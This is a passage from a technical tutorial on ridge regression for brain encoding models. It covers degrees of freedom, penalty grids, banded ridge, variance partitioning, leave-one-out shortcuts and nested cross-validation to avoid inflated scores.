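| B, λ = 10 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 2.94 |
| B, λ = 45.8 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 1.51 |

At λ = 10, the mapping from network B has almost twice the effective degrees of freedom (df) of the mapping from network A. To match network A's df of 1.51, the researcher has to raise the penalty for network B to about 45.8. For a given total variance and number of directions, an even spectrum always gives the largest df, so a shared penalty restricts mappings from networks with steep spectra more.

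The df also depends on the scale of the activations. If network A's activations were all ten times as large, they would carry the same information, but their squared singular values would be 100 times as large, and the df at λ = 10 would rise from 1.51 to 3.40.

Some studies do use one penalty throughout. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, set λ to $10^{-14}$ for 516 layers from 32 vision networks. A penalty this small leaves df at about the rank of $X$, so the spectra make almost no difference to it. They trained on 60 per cent of the images, so a layer with more units than images would have a df of about 81 for the dataset of 135 textures and about 1,920 for the dataset of 3,200 objects. A shared penalty of 10 or 1,000 would be much harder to defend.

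### Penalty grids laid out in degrees of freedom

Researchers usually try penalties spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Rokem and Kay (2020), in *Fractional ridge regression*, used a grid of zero and 20 positive values from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{5.5}$ as their standard. They found that several values at each end of the grid gave practically the same fit. Nine of the 20 positive penalties put df within 0.05 of either 4 or 0 on network A above, and 13 do so on network B.

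An alternative is to choose the df values first and work out the penalties from them. Because df falls steadily with λ, each value between 0 and the rank of $X$ corresponds to exactly one penalty:

| df | λ for network A | λ for network B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 27.8 |
| 1 | 34.4 | 83.3 |

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, built their grid this way. They predicted magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which track the magnetic fields of brain activity, from GPT-2's activations for the words of an audiobook. They sampled df values, found the λ for each by Newton's method, and chose among these penalties by generalised cross-validation, an approximation to leave-one-out. Newton's method repeatedly replaces λ with

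$$\lambda + \frac{\mathrm{df}(\lambda)-\text{target df}}{\sum_j s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)^2}.$$

For network A and a target df of 2, the successive values of λ, starting from 0, are 0.18, 0.74, 1.83, 2.83 and 3.14, and they converge to 3.16. They never overshoot, because df falls more and more slowly as λ grows.

Azizpour and colleagues describe a df grid running from 1 to the number of words, which was 80,472 in the MEG data. But they had first reduced GPT-2's 768 activations to 50 principal components, so no penalty could give their main regressions a df above 50. Such a grid should stop at the rank of the regression's input matrix. They also found that the best λ hardly changed across time points, recording sites and participants, and then fixed one value per dataset.

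Rokem and Kay use a different scale, the length of the ridge weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) divided by the length of the unpenalised one. The researcher chooses fractions, such as 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. The algorithm computes the fraction for many penalties, from a thousandth of the smallest squared singular value to a thousand times the largest, and interpolates to find the λ for each chosen fraction.

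This fraction depends on the target as well as the activations. In the earlier example with singular values of 10, 3 and 1 and λ = 9, the fraction is 0.20. It would be 0.92 if the target followed only the first direction, although df is 1.52 in both cases.

A grid of degrees of freedom gives every voxel the same candidate penalties, whereas a grid of fractions gives different voxels different penalties. The second is useful because voxels can need different amounts of shrinkage. Rokem and Kay predicted responses to 9,841 photographs from the local contrast in 625 regions of each image. For one voxel, the best fraction was 0.15 and the held-out $R^2$ was 4 per cent. For another, the best fraction was 0.35 and the held-out $R^2$ was 13 per cent. Across the brain, voxels that the model predicted better generally needed less shrinkage, and so a higher fraction.

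Fixing the fraction has a small drawback. It makes λ depend on the training targets, so the trace no longer gives the exact gap between training error and fresh error. Tibshirani makes the same point about penalising the weights and limiting their size, which produce the same set of possible fits but can have different df.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse with df

A model can have far more parameters than degrees of freedom, as with the 5,000 weights and 30 degrees of freedom, or it can have fewer. Tibshirani simulated 20 examples with 10 predictors and used best-subset selection, which finds the best-fitting combination of predictors of a given size and fits their weights by least squares. When the procedure kept just under three predictors on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom. The lasso also chooses its predictors from the data, but its degrees of freedom equal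 the average number it keeps, because shrinking their weights offsets the flexibility it gains from choosing.

Effective dimensionality depends only on the spectrum, so it does not change with λ. A common version is $(\sum_j s_j^2)^2/\sum_j s_j^4$, which is 1.22 for network A and 4 for network B. Both networks have a df of 4 without a penalty, and both can have a df of 1.51 with suitable penalties, so neither effective dimensionality nor df determines the other. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same name for a different quantity, a property of a statistical model that changes with the number of observations.

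The third quantity is the flexibility added by the researcher's search over settings. The trace treats λ, the layer and the preprocessing as fixed. If the researcher tries several settings and keeps whichever fits best, the choice also adapts to the noise in the targets. In 1998, Ye proposed "generalised degrees of freedom" for such cases. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, describe it as a measure of sensitivity and apply it to methods such as random forests, which have no useful parameter count. To estimate it, one perturbs the targets slightly, reruns the whole procedure, including selection, and records how much each prediction changes with its own target. An encoding study would have to repeat the search over layers and penalties for each perturbation.

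Ye calculated the exact degrees of freedom used in choosing the best *k* predictors when the candidates are uncorrelated and unrelated to the target. The number is the expected sum of the *k* largest of a set of squared standard normal variables, one for each candidate. Choosing the better of two predictors therefore uses about 1.64 degrees of freedom, compared with 1 for a predictor chosen in advance.

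Selection can raise the df far more when there is a signal. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, found df approaching 7 for a choice between two one-predictor fits, although a fit using both predictors has only 2. This happens when both predictors have strong effects and fit about equally well. A little noise can then switch the choice from one to the other, and the predictions jump. Janson and colleagues conclude that df can be a misleading measure of a model's complexity. That is a fair warning about procedures that select, but ridge regression with a fixed penalty has no such jumps.

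The number of degrees of freedom (df) that a search adds depends mostly on how different the candidates are. In *Excess Optimism*, Tibshirani and Rosset study the effect of picking the setting with the lowest training error after correcting it by the df formula. If the setting is a single amount of shrinkage applied equally to every direction, the choice adds between 0 and 2 degrees of freedom. If the candidates are nested sets of predictors, each containing the one before, and there is no signal, it adds at most 10, however many sets there are. But a search over all subsets of *p* uncorrelated predictors adds about 0.42*p*, or 42 for 100 predictors, according to an approximation by Breiman that they cite.

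These results suggest that tuning one ridge penalty adds little flexibility, though they do not cover uneven spectra or selection by cross-validation. Choosing among layers, networks and ways of preparing the activations could add more, because the candidates may give quite different predictions. Azizpour and colleagues used GPT-2's eighth layer because it predicted slightly better than the twelfth, and the limit of 50 on their df does not account for that choice. The general remedy is to keep the test data out of the search, as nested cross-validation does.

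### What a reported df is good for

A reader can interpret df without knowing the singular values or how the paper scaled λ, but would need both to interpret λ itself. With 400 training examples, a df of 30 means that the penalty has restricted the mapping heavily, while a df of 390 means that the mapping nearly reproduces its training data. When a paper compares layers or networks, reporting df for each one (with its range across voxels, if λ differs between voxels) also shows whether the higher score came with a more flexible mapping.

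Going further and forcing every network to the same df would be a mistake. In the example, A has a df of 1.51 at a penalty of 10, and B has the same df at a penalty of 45.8. If the target follows the first direction, the mapping from A keeps 91 per cent of it and the mapping from B keeps only 38 per cent. If the target follows the third direction, A keeps 9 per cent and B still keeps 38. The df is the same in all four cases because it does not depend on the target. The best df can also differ between networks, so a df that suits one may over-penalise the other. It is fairer to use held-out data to choose each network's penalty and to report the resulting df. A plot of score against df for each network would also show whether their ranking depends on the df chosen.

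## When should groups of features get separate penalties?

To test whether GPT2-XL predicts a voxel's response for reasons other than sentence length, a researcher can put sentence length and the activations from one GPT2-XL layer into the same regression. Sentence length is a single column, while the layer supplies 1,600. If all 1,601 columns share a penalty, the regression tends to understate what sentence length contributes.

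Suppose the researcher z-scores every column over 384 sentences. The sentence-length column then has a squared singular value of 384. The activations have 1,600 times as much variance in total, much of it usually along a few directions, so the best penalty for them may be large, say 10,000. If the same penalty applies to sentence length and the layer hardly varies with length, the regression keeps only 384/(384 + 10,000), or 3.7 per cent, of the part of the voxel's response that follows length. If 50 of the units track length exactly, the regression keeps 66 per cent of that part, but it spreads the weight evenly over 51 identical columns. The sentence-length column then supplies only 1.3 of those 66 percentage points, and the layer gets credit for the rest.

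Feghhi and colleagues gave small sets of features their own penalty for this reason. Groups of features also need different penalties when they differ in units of measurement, correlation, sparsity or predictive power, according to *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading*.

### One penalty per band

Banded ridge regression minimises

$$\Big\|y-\sum_i X_iw_i\Big\|^2+\sum_i\lambda_i\|w_i\|^2,$$

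where $X_i$ holds the features of band *i* and $w_i$ their weights. Any program for ordinary ridge regression can solve this after a change of scale. If one divides each band by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ and multiplies its weights by the same number, the predictions $X_iw_i$ stay the same and the penalty becomes the plain sum of the squared new weights. Banded ridge is therefore ordinary ridge with a penalty of 1 on rescaled bands, which is how *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) computes it.

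In the case where the layer hardly varies with sentence length, a separate penalty of 40 for sentence length keeps 384/424, or 91 per cent, of its effect. Multiplying the sentence-length column by 15.8 and leaving λ at 10,000 gives the same result. Any z-scoring has to come before this rescaling, because z-scoring afterwards would undo it.

The *n* × *n* form shows the role of each band more directly. The predictions for the training examples are

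$$\hat y = K(K+I_n)^{-1}y, \qquad K=\sum_i \frac{1}{\lambda_i}X_iX_i^\top.$$

Each band enters through its matrix of dot products between examples, called a kernel, with weight $1/\lambda_i$.

### Priors with more structure

Ordinary ridge gives every weight the same prior variance, while banded ridge gives the weights in band *i* a variance proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. Both are special cases of Tikhonov regression, which allows any prior covariance matrix Σ and penalises $w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w$. A researcher can choose Σ to reflect an expectation that certain weights are similar.

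*Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors* argued for Tikhonov regression in fMRI. Nunez-Elizalde (2018), in *Using multiple high-dimensional feature spaces to model brain activity*, covers the same material with detailed results. The computation again reduces to ordinary ridge if we write Σ as $BB^\top$, fit the model on the columns of $XB$, and multiply the resulting weights by $B$.

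For example, $X$ might record which words a listener heard at each moment, and $B$ might hold a vector for each word, built from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Ridge regression on the vectors is then the same as regression on the individual words with a prior that words with similar vectors have similar weights. Nunez-Elizalde tested this prior on recordings of people listening to about two hours of stories. On a held-out story, it raised the mean correlation from 0.005 to 0.037, and the number of significantly predicted voxels from about 300 to about 15,000, out of roughly 150,000.

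A poorly chosen penalty structure can make predictions worse. Blood oxygen peaks several seconds after the brain activity that causes it, so fMRI models usually include several delayed copies of each feature. Nunez-Elizalde compared three priors on how the weights vary across the delays, using recordings of people watching films. Among the 10,000 best-predicted voxels, a prior based on the known shape of the blood response gave a mean correlation of 0.55, a prior with equal and independent variances gave 0.53, and a prior favouring smooth changes gave 0.45. Across all voxels, the equal-variance prior did best.

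One group of features held 6,555 measures of local motion in the films, and the other held 1,705 labels for objects and actions. Banded ridge regression, which gives each group its own penalty, predicted about 40,000 of roughly 230,000 voxels significantly, compared with about 20,000 for a shared penalty. On their own, the motion features predicted many voxels in higher visual areas. This can happen when motion is correlated with content, for example if vehicles in the films tend to cross the lower half of the screen. In the joint model, the labels accounted for much of that predictive power.

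### How a band drops out

As $\lambda_i$ grows, the weights of band *i* shrink towards zero until the band has practically no effect on the predictions. Cross-validation tends to choose a $\lambda_i$ this large if the band does not help predict the left-out data. A shared penalty cannot remove the effect of one band alone, because a value large enough to shrink that band's weights to near zero would do the same to the weights of every other band.

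Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, showed the effect in simulations with three bands, A, B and C. When only A and B predicted the target, ordinary ridge lost accuracy by fitting noise with C, while banded ridge ignored C. When all three predicted the target but B was a subset of A, ordinary ridge used all three, while banded ridge used only A and C.

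One comparison of banded and ordinary ridge used recordings of 85,483 voxels in a person watching short films. The films were described with 22 groups of features, or bands, ranging from local motion to the meaning of the speech. The models were trained on 3,572 time points and tested on 807. Banded ridge predicted the test data better than ordinary ridge fitted to all 22 bands together, and better than ordinary ridge fitted to the single best band for each voxel.

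To count how many bands a model used, they divided its score into shares $\rho_i$ that sum to one and computed

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\rho_i\log\rho_i\Big).$$

This effective number of bands is *k* if *k* bands contribute equally, and 1.65 if two bands have shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Among voxels with a held-out $R^2$ above 0.05, it was mostly between 2.4 and 10.3 for ordinary ridge and between 1.0 and 3.7 for banded ridge. Dupré la Tour and colleagues attribute the better predictions partly to this selection. The effective number shows that selection took place, but some of the gain may come from giving the remaining bands more suitable penalties.

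Dupré la Tour and colleagues also treated seven layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, as seven bands. Many studies assign each voxel the layer that predicts it best, but neighbouring layers often predict almost equally well, so a small change in the data can change which one is chosen. The team instead averaged the layer numbers for each voxel, weighting each layer by its share of the joint model's score. With a shared penalty, almost every layer contributed to each voxel, which pulled the averages towards the middle of the network. If all seven layers had equal shares, the average would be 4 whatever the voxel responded to. Separate penalties reduced this bias.

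### Searching for the penalties

With two bands, a researcher can try every pair of penalties on a grid. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* uses 18 values per band, from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{16}$, which makes 324 pairs. The same grid for 22 bands would have about $4\times10^{27}$ combinations.

A different ratio of penalties also changes the directions of the combined kernel, so the single decomposition that serves every λ in ordinary ridge no longer suffices. Dupré la Tour and colleagues get round this by separating the ratios from the overall strength. They write $\lambda_i=\mu/p_i$, where μ is an overall penalty and the band weights $p_i$ are positive and sum to one. Their random search then works as follows:

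1. Draw a set of band weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that sum to one. Its settings control how often a few bands receive nearly all the weight.
2. Add up the kernels with these weights and decompose the result once for each cross-validation split.
3. Use the decomposition to try every value of μ on every voxel.
4. For each voxel, keep the band weights and μ with the lowest validation error so far, then draw again.

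Each draw needs only one decomposition for all voxels, so it takes little more computation for 100,000 voxels than for 1,000. But the number of draws needed to cover the possible combinations of penalties grows exponentially with the number of bands.

Penalties for individual bands can fall outside the range of the overall penalty μ. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) usually varied its overall penalty only between 1 and 1,000. In a random search, a band with a weight of 0.0001 has a penalty of ten million when the overall penalty is 1,000. In a direct grid over the $\lambda_i$, the top value must itself be large enough to remove a band.

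Dupré la Tour and colleagues' other method, gradient descent, starts from the best shared penalty for each voxel and repeatedly adjusts the logarithm of each $\lambda_i$ in the direction that lowers the validation error. The gradient has to account for how the fitted weights change with the penalties. Adding bands makes each step slower but does not require more steps. The amount of computation grows with the number of voxels, because each voxel's penalties are optimised separately.

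On three fMRI datasets, random search was faster than gradient descent, even with 22 bands, and the group's earlier Bayesian search was slower than both by several orders of magnitude. The group recommends random search for all voxels, followed by gradient descent for the best-predicted ones, because the Dirichlet draws used in random search favour some mixtures of bands over others.

Their free Python package, Himalaya, includes both methods. The Gallant Lab's *Fit a voxelwise encoding model with both WordNet and motion-energy features* is a worked example with two bands, 3,600 training time points and 6,849 voxels. With 20 draws and 20 values of μ, the fit takes about six minutes on a graphics processor and can take more than an hour without one.

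### Estimating penalties from the training data

Fuglsang, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring an EM-algorithm for banded regression in computational neuroscience*, estimate the penalties without any validation data. They use expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two calculations. Given a noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a prior variance $\tau_i^2$ for the weights of each band, it first computes the mean $m_i$ and covariance $S_i$ of those weights in light of the training data. It then updates each prior variance to

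$$\tau_i^2 \leftarrow \frac{\|m_i\|^2+\mathrm{tr}(S_i)+2g}{d_i+2g+2},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of features in the band and *g* is a small constant that the researcher chooses. It updates $\sigma^2$ in a similar way and repeats both steps until the values settle. The penalty for each band is $\sigma^2/\tau_i^2$. If a band's weights come out small, its prior variance falls and its penalty rises, which shrinks the weights further in the next round.

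The first test of EM used fMRI recordings of five people listening to music, with 10 genre labels, 32 measures of the sound spectrum and 400 columns of random noise as predictors. EM predicted better than ordinary ridge for all five people. Among each person's 10,000 best-predicted voxels, the average gain in correlation was between 0.03 and 0.06. The second test reconstructed the loudness of speech from the scalp recordings of 19 people, and EM raised the mean correlation from 0.127 to 0.137. Both tests compared EM with a shared penalty, so they don't show whether it predicts better than cross-validated banded ridge.

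In the music data, a shared penalty also produced a misleading brain map. Voxels in auditory areas carry more signal, so cross-validation chose smaller penalties for them, which left larger weights on every column, including the noise columns. Predictions from the noise columns alone therefore varied most in auditory areas, making it look as if those areas responded to random numbers. The pattern disappeared with EM.

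EM's results depend on *g*, which keeps the prior variances from reaching zero. Fuglsang and colleagues simulated two predictors that both affected the target, with noise about 100 times as strong as the signal. With 512 examples and *g* = 0.0001, EM often shrank one of the real effects almost to zero, and occasionally both. Setting *g* to 0.01 made this less common. The method also requires a lot of computation when there are many features, because it repeatedly inverts a large matrix. Fuglsang and colleagues offer a faster version for many voxels, in which all voxels share the same penalties.

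### Dividing the score among bands

A joint model's $R^2$ does not show how much each band contributed. The most common measure of that is unique variance, the amount by which the score rises when band B joins band A:

$$R^2(A+B)-R^2(A).$$

The shared variance is what remains of the joint score after subtracting the unique variance of each band. It equals $R^2(A)+R^2(B)-R^2(A+B)$.

Suppose bands A and B each have one feature with variance 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. The target is 0.4 times A's feature plus 0.2 times B's feature plus independent noise, with a total variance of 1. With unlimited data and no penalty, A alone scores 0.25, B alone scores 0.16 and both together score 0.28. The unique variance is 0.12 for A and 0.03 for B, and they share 0.13.

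A full partition requires a separate regression for every combination of bands, which means three regressions for two bands but about 4.2 million for 22. Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore adapted an older statistic, the product measure, to held-out data. It needs only the joint model. If $\hat y_i=X_iw_i$ is the part of the prediction $\hat y$ that comes from band *i*, and the target has mean zero, the band's share is

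$$R_i^2=\frac{\sum_t \hat y_{i,t}\,(2y_t-\hat y_t)}{\sum_t y_t^2},$$

where *t* runs over the held-out examples. The shares add up to the joint $R^2$. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) used this measure to divide its scores among social, descriptive and visual features.

Another option is the Shapley value, which averages the gain from adding a band over every order in which the bands could enter. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) offers it alongside unique variance for groups of language-model features, where about 22 per cent of the variance was shared. In the two-band example, the measures give:

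| Measure | Band A | Band B | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique variance | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Product measure | 0.20 | 0.08 | – | 0.28 |
| Shapley value | 0.185 | 0.095 | – | 0.28 |

Researchers could therefore report that band B explains 16, 9.5, 8 or 3 per cent of the variance, depending on which question they want to answer. To find out whether a language model predicts anything beyond sentence length, they need the model's unique variance.

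The product measure also depends on the penalties. Band B adds only 0.03 to the score, so cross-validation on a small dataset could easily choose a penalty large enough to effectively remove it. The joint score would then be 0.25, all credited to A. The measure describes what each band contributed to the fitted model, which may be less than the band could have contributed.

A share can be negative. In an example from Dupré la Tour and colleagues, the target is *v* and the two features are *u* − *v* and 2*v* − *u*, where *u* and *v* are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The features add up to the target, but the product measure gives the first a share of −1 and the second a share of 2. Shared variance can also be negative. If the features are *v* + *u* and *u*, their scores are 0.5 and 0 when fitted alone and 1 when fitted together, so the shared variance is −0.5. The feature *u* is unrelated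 to the target but has a unique variance of 0.5, because the regression can use it to subtract the irrelevant part of *v* + *u*. A band can therefore have unique variance without predicting the target by itself.

### Why a joint model can score below one of its parts

Adding a band of features can lower the held-out score, even though it can't reduce the information available to the regression. When Feghhi and colleagues added the activations of an untrained GPT2-XL to sentence length and position, the average score fell in both experiments.

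In principle, banded ridge should prevent this by switching off the harmful band. Feghhi and colleagues began each search by trying every combination that removed one or more bands. But the choice depends on validation data, and brain data are noisy. Suppose that adding a band lowers a voxel's expected score by 0.002, and that the validation estimate of this change has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Keeping the band will then give the better validation score in 42 per cent of such voxels.

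For some analyses, they corrected the joint score in each voxel by replacing it with the highest score among the joint model and its sub-models, seven scores in all when there are three bands. This prevents a useless band from making the joint model look worse than its parts, but it biases the score upward because it selects the best model using the test scores. When they compared models with and without GPT2-XL, they took the maximum for both, so part of the bias should cancel.

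### The cost of more penalties

Each extra penalty gives the search more chances to fit noise in the validation data. If 18 settings were equally good and their validation scores had independent errors, the best score would overestimate that setting's performance by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. With 324 settings, it would do so by about 2.9. Neighbouring settings give similar predictions, so the real overestimate is smaller, but it grows with the number of bands. Fuglsang and colleagues warn that tuning many penalties by cross-validation carries a considerable risk of overfitting when data are limited and noisy.

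Himalaya's random search has an option that reduces this risk. It chooses the largest overall penalty whose validation score is within one standard deviation of the best, rather than the penalty with the best score.

Using fewer bands also helps. Feghhi and colleagues put word vectors, syntactic features and GPT2-XL's activations in a single band because this predicted better in preliminary tests. They gave sentence length and position a separate band, which kept the separate penalty where the difference in size was greatest. A researcher who predicts latitude from thousands of activations could likewise give a few nuisance variables, such as the length of each place name, their own band.

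### When bands overlap

Separate penalties cannot be used to distinguish two identical bands. If $X_1=X_2$, the combined kernel depends only on $1/\lambda_1+1/\lambda_2$, so a penalty of 20 on each band gives the same predictions as a penalty of 10 on one band and an infinite penalty on the other. In Dupré la Tour and colleagues' simulation with identical bands A and B, banded ridge used both bands in some repetitions and only one in others.

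Adjacent layers of a network can be similar enough for small chance variations in the data to determine which one the regression keeps. Averaging the layer numbers reduces the problem, since a switch from layer 4 to layer 5 moves the average by at most 1. Layers further apart are usually easier to separate. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) gave separate penalties to layers 0 and 12 of a language model to check results from fitting each layer alone. Repeating the fit with different folds and random draws would show whether a choice between layers is stable.

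A band with a share near zero may therefore still carry information about the target. In the two-band example, B scores 0.16 alone and has a real effect, but its share is zero if cross-validation switches it off. Fuglsang and colleagues caution against reading such a result as evidence that the brain does not encode the feature. Reporting each band's standalone score next to its share of the joint model helps distinguish a redundant band from one that predicts nothing.

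A good score alone can mislead in the opposite direction. Fuglsang and colleagues simulated a response that depended only on the sound spectrum of speech, then fitted it with both the spectrum and phonetic features, which correlate with the spectrum. EM correctly gave the phonetic features almost no weight, while ordinary ridge gave them a plausible-looking response. When they fitted ordinary ridge to the phonetic features alone, the false response appeared at every penalty they tried. Separate penalties can correct this kind of error only if the model includes the band that the response depends on. In real speech, sounds, phonetic features and brain responses may all depend on causes that nobody has measured.

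## How is the penalty chosen without inflating the score?

Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation over a grid of penalties. The grid is normally evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the shrinkage of each direction depends only on the ratio of λ to its squared singular value. Researchers add up each penalty's squared errors across the left-out folds, then refit the regression on all the training data with the penalty that had the smallest total.

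The refit uses more examples than the fits used to choose the penalty. If the regression minimises the sum of squared errors, as in the formulas above, λ can stay the same. But some software minimises the average error per example, so the same λ penalises the weights more heavily when there are more examples. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *RAPTOR*. They chose the penalty for logistic probes, which predict a yes-or-no label, using 64 per cent of their examples for training and 16 per cent for validation. They then multiplied the penalty by 64/80 and refitted the probes on both sets together.

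### The edges of the grid

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the study of injected concepts, used a grid of 25 penalties from 0.01 to 100 million, each about 2.6 times the one before. Three-fold cross-validation selected a penalty of about 14.7 million in each of five rounds. This is the third-highest value on the grid, so a grid that stopped at a million would have missed it. The penalty is less extreme relative to the scale of the activations. The activation patterns have an average length of 4,664, so the average squared singular value over 400 training concepts is about 22 million. At this penalty, a direction with that squared singular value keeps about 60 per cent of its least-squares contribution.

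If the search picks a value at either end of the grid, the researcher should usually extend the grid and search again. Extending it upward doesn't help when a voxel's response is unrelated to the activations, because the best prediction is then the mean, which corresponds to an infinite penalty. A brain map with many such voxels will therefore have many choices at the top of any grid. There is also no need to extend the grid downward once λ is far below the smallest squared singular value, since lower values give practically the same fit.

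### Leaving out one example at a time

Leave-one-out validation seems to require *n* regressions for each penalty, but ridge regression needs only one. Let $p_i$ be the prediction for example *i* from a regression trained on all the other examples. Now replace the target $y_i$ with $p_i$ and fit all *n* examples. The weights stay the same, because the added example already has an error of zero. In the full regression, changing that one target by $p_i-y_i$ moves the example's own prediction by $H_{ii}(p_i-y_i)$, where $H_{ii}$ is the example's leverage, its entry on the diagonal of $H$. Hence $p_i=\hat y_i+H_{ii}(p_i-y_i)$, which rearranges to

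$$y_i-p_i=\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-H_{ii}}.$$

An example's left-out error is its training residual divided by one minus its leverage. In the earlier case of two examples and three units, ridge regression with λ = 1 predicted 1.75 and −0.25 for targets of 3 and −1. Both leverages are 0.625, so the residuals of 1.25 and −0.75 become left-out errors of 3.33 and −2. Refitting the regression on the second example alone confirms the first error, because it then predicts −0.33 for the target of 3.

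*Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (Cao and Stringer, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for a whole fold *F*. The left-out errors are $(I-H_{FF})^{-1}r_F$, where $r_F$ contains the training residuals of the examples in the fold and $H_{FF}$ is the block of $H$ for those examples. *k*-fold validation therefore also needs only one fit per penalty.

The shortcut treats the columns of $X$ as fixed. If the researcher z-scored the activations or computed principal components with the left-out example included, that example has influenced the features, and the formula does not correct for this. When units outnumber examples, very small penalties also make the formula numerically unstable, because the residual and one minus the leverage both approach zero. The equivalent ratio $(Gy)_i/G_{ii}$, where $G=(XX^\top+\lambda I_n)^{-1}$, is safer to compute because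 the factor of λ shared by those two quantities has cancelled.

Generalised cross-validation, which Golub, Heath and Wahba proposed in 1979, replaces each leverage with the average leverage, df/*n*:

$$\mathrm{GCV}(\lambda)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-\mathrm{df}/n}\right)^2.$$

Generalised cross-validation agrees exactly with leave-one-out when all leverages are equal. The two can differ when a few examples have high leverage, such as a sentence unlike any other in the set. If that sentence has a leverage of 0.9 and a residual of 0.2, its left-out error is 2, but generalised cross-validation gives 0.29 when the average leverage is 0.3. Neither method is suitable when neighbouring examples share noise, because both keep an example's neighbours in the training data.

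### One penalty for all targets or one for each

Targets with more noise need larger penalties. In the earlier example with singular values of 10, 3 and 1 and true weights of 1, the best penalty is 1 for a voxel with a noise variance of 1, and 9 for a voxel with a noise variance of 9. The expected squared errors are:

| Penalty | Voxel with noise variance 1 | Voxel with noise variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
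| 1 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 15.3 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 13.7 |

A shared penalty of 3 gives each voxel an error 12 to 16 per cent above its best, while using either voxel's own penalty for both raises the other's error by more. Real targets also differ in noise. Williams and Wehbe (2021), in *Behavior measures are predicted by how information is encoded*, fitted ridge regressions to brain recordings of 176 people, once for 268 brain regions and once for single voxels. Regions were easier to predict, probably because averaging over their voxels removes noise.

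Choosing a separate penalty for each voxel adds little computation, but each choice depends on the validation errors of a single noisy voxel. A shared penalty is chosen using the average error across all voxels, so it varies less from one dataset to another. Separate penalties are usually worthwhile with thousands of examples per voxel, but with a few hundred, one penalty for each brain region may be a better compromise.

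### Why the winning score is too high

Each validation score is a setting's true accuracy plus some error. The setting with the highest score is often one whose error happened to be favourable, so its score tends to overstate its accuracy on new data, even if each setting's validation score is unbiased.

A target of pure noise shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose a researcher fits such a target from each of 24 layers and scores the predictions on 100 validation examples. The true correlation is zero for every layer, but the measured correlations vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the 24 correlations were independent, the highest would on average be 1.95 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.20. Layers of one network are not independent, and if the predictions of any two layers correlate at 0.75, the expected maximum halves to about 0.10.

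The penalty can be added to the calculation by assuming, as a simplification, that it only scales a layer's predictions up or down. If a layer's validation correlation is *r*, the best scaling gives an $R^2$ of $r^2$ when *r* is positive and 0 when it is negative. The expected winning scores for pure noise are then:

| What the researcher chooses on 100 validation examples | Correlation | $R^2$ |
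|---|---|---|
| Penalty only, one layer | 0 | 0.005 |
| Penalty and best of 24 similar layers | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| Penalty and best of 24 unrelated layers | 0.20 | 0.041 |

On new data, the average correlation would be zero in every row, and $R^2$ would be slightly negative. Tuning the penalty for one layer inflates the score very little, in line with the few degrees of freedom it adds. Most of the inflation comes from choosing the layer.

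Averaging over voxels does not remove this bias if the layer is chosen separately for each voxel. With 10,000 voxels of pure noise, each voxel's chosen layer would be the one that scored highest by chance, and the average of these highest correlations would still be 0.10 or 0.20. Choosing one layer for all voxels by its average score is much safer if the noise is mostly independent across voxels, because averaging then cancels the noise before the layer is chosen.

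Varma and Simon demonstrated the problem for classifiers in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (2006). They generated datasets in which two classes did not differ, tuned classifiers by cross-validation, and recorded the error rate of the best setting. An unbiased estimate would average 50 per cent, but the estimate was below 30 per cent in 38 per cent of the datasets for support vector machines and in 18.5 per cent for shrunken centroids, a simpler method. Nested cross-validation brought the estimates close to the error on independent data.

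Cawley and Talbot describe a second problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). A search that fits the noise in the validation data also tends to end on a worse setting, so true accuracy falls while reported accuracy rises. They found these effects are often as large as the differences between the learning methods being compared.

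### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation keeps the examples that measure accuracy out of every choice. With five outer folds and three inner folds, it works as follows:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds, keeping related examples together, and set one fold aside as test data.
2. Divide the other four folds, the outer training data, into three inner folds.
3. For every combination of layer, number of principal components and penalty, fit the regression on two inner folds and score it on the third, leaving out each inner fold in turn. Compute the scaling and the components afresh each time from the two folds used for fitting.
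4. Keep the combination with the best average inner score.
5. Recompute the scaling and the components on all the outer training data, refit the regression with the chosen combination, and predict the test fold once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with each of the other outer folds as test data, and compute the score from the test predictions.

For one layer and 25 penalties, this takes 380 regressions. The penalties can share a decomposition of the activations, so it needs only 20 decompositions. Searching over 24 layers raises the number of decompositions to 365, which is still practical for a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

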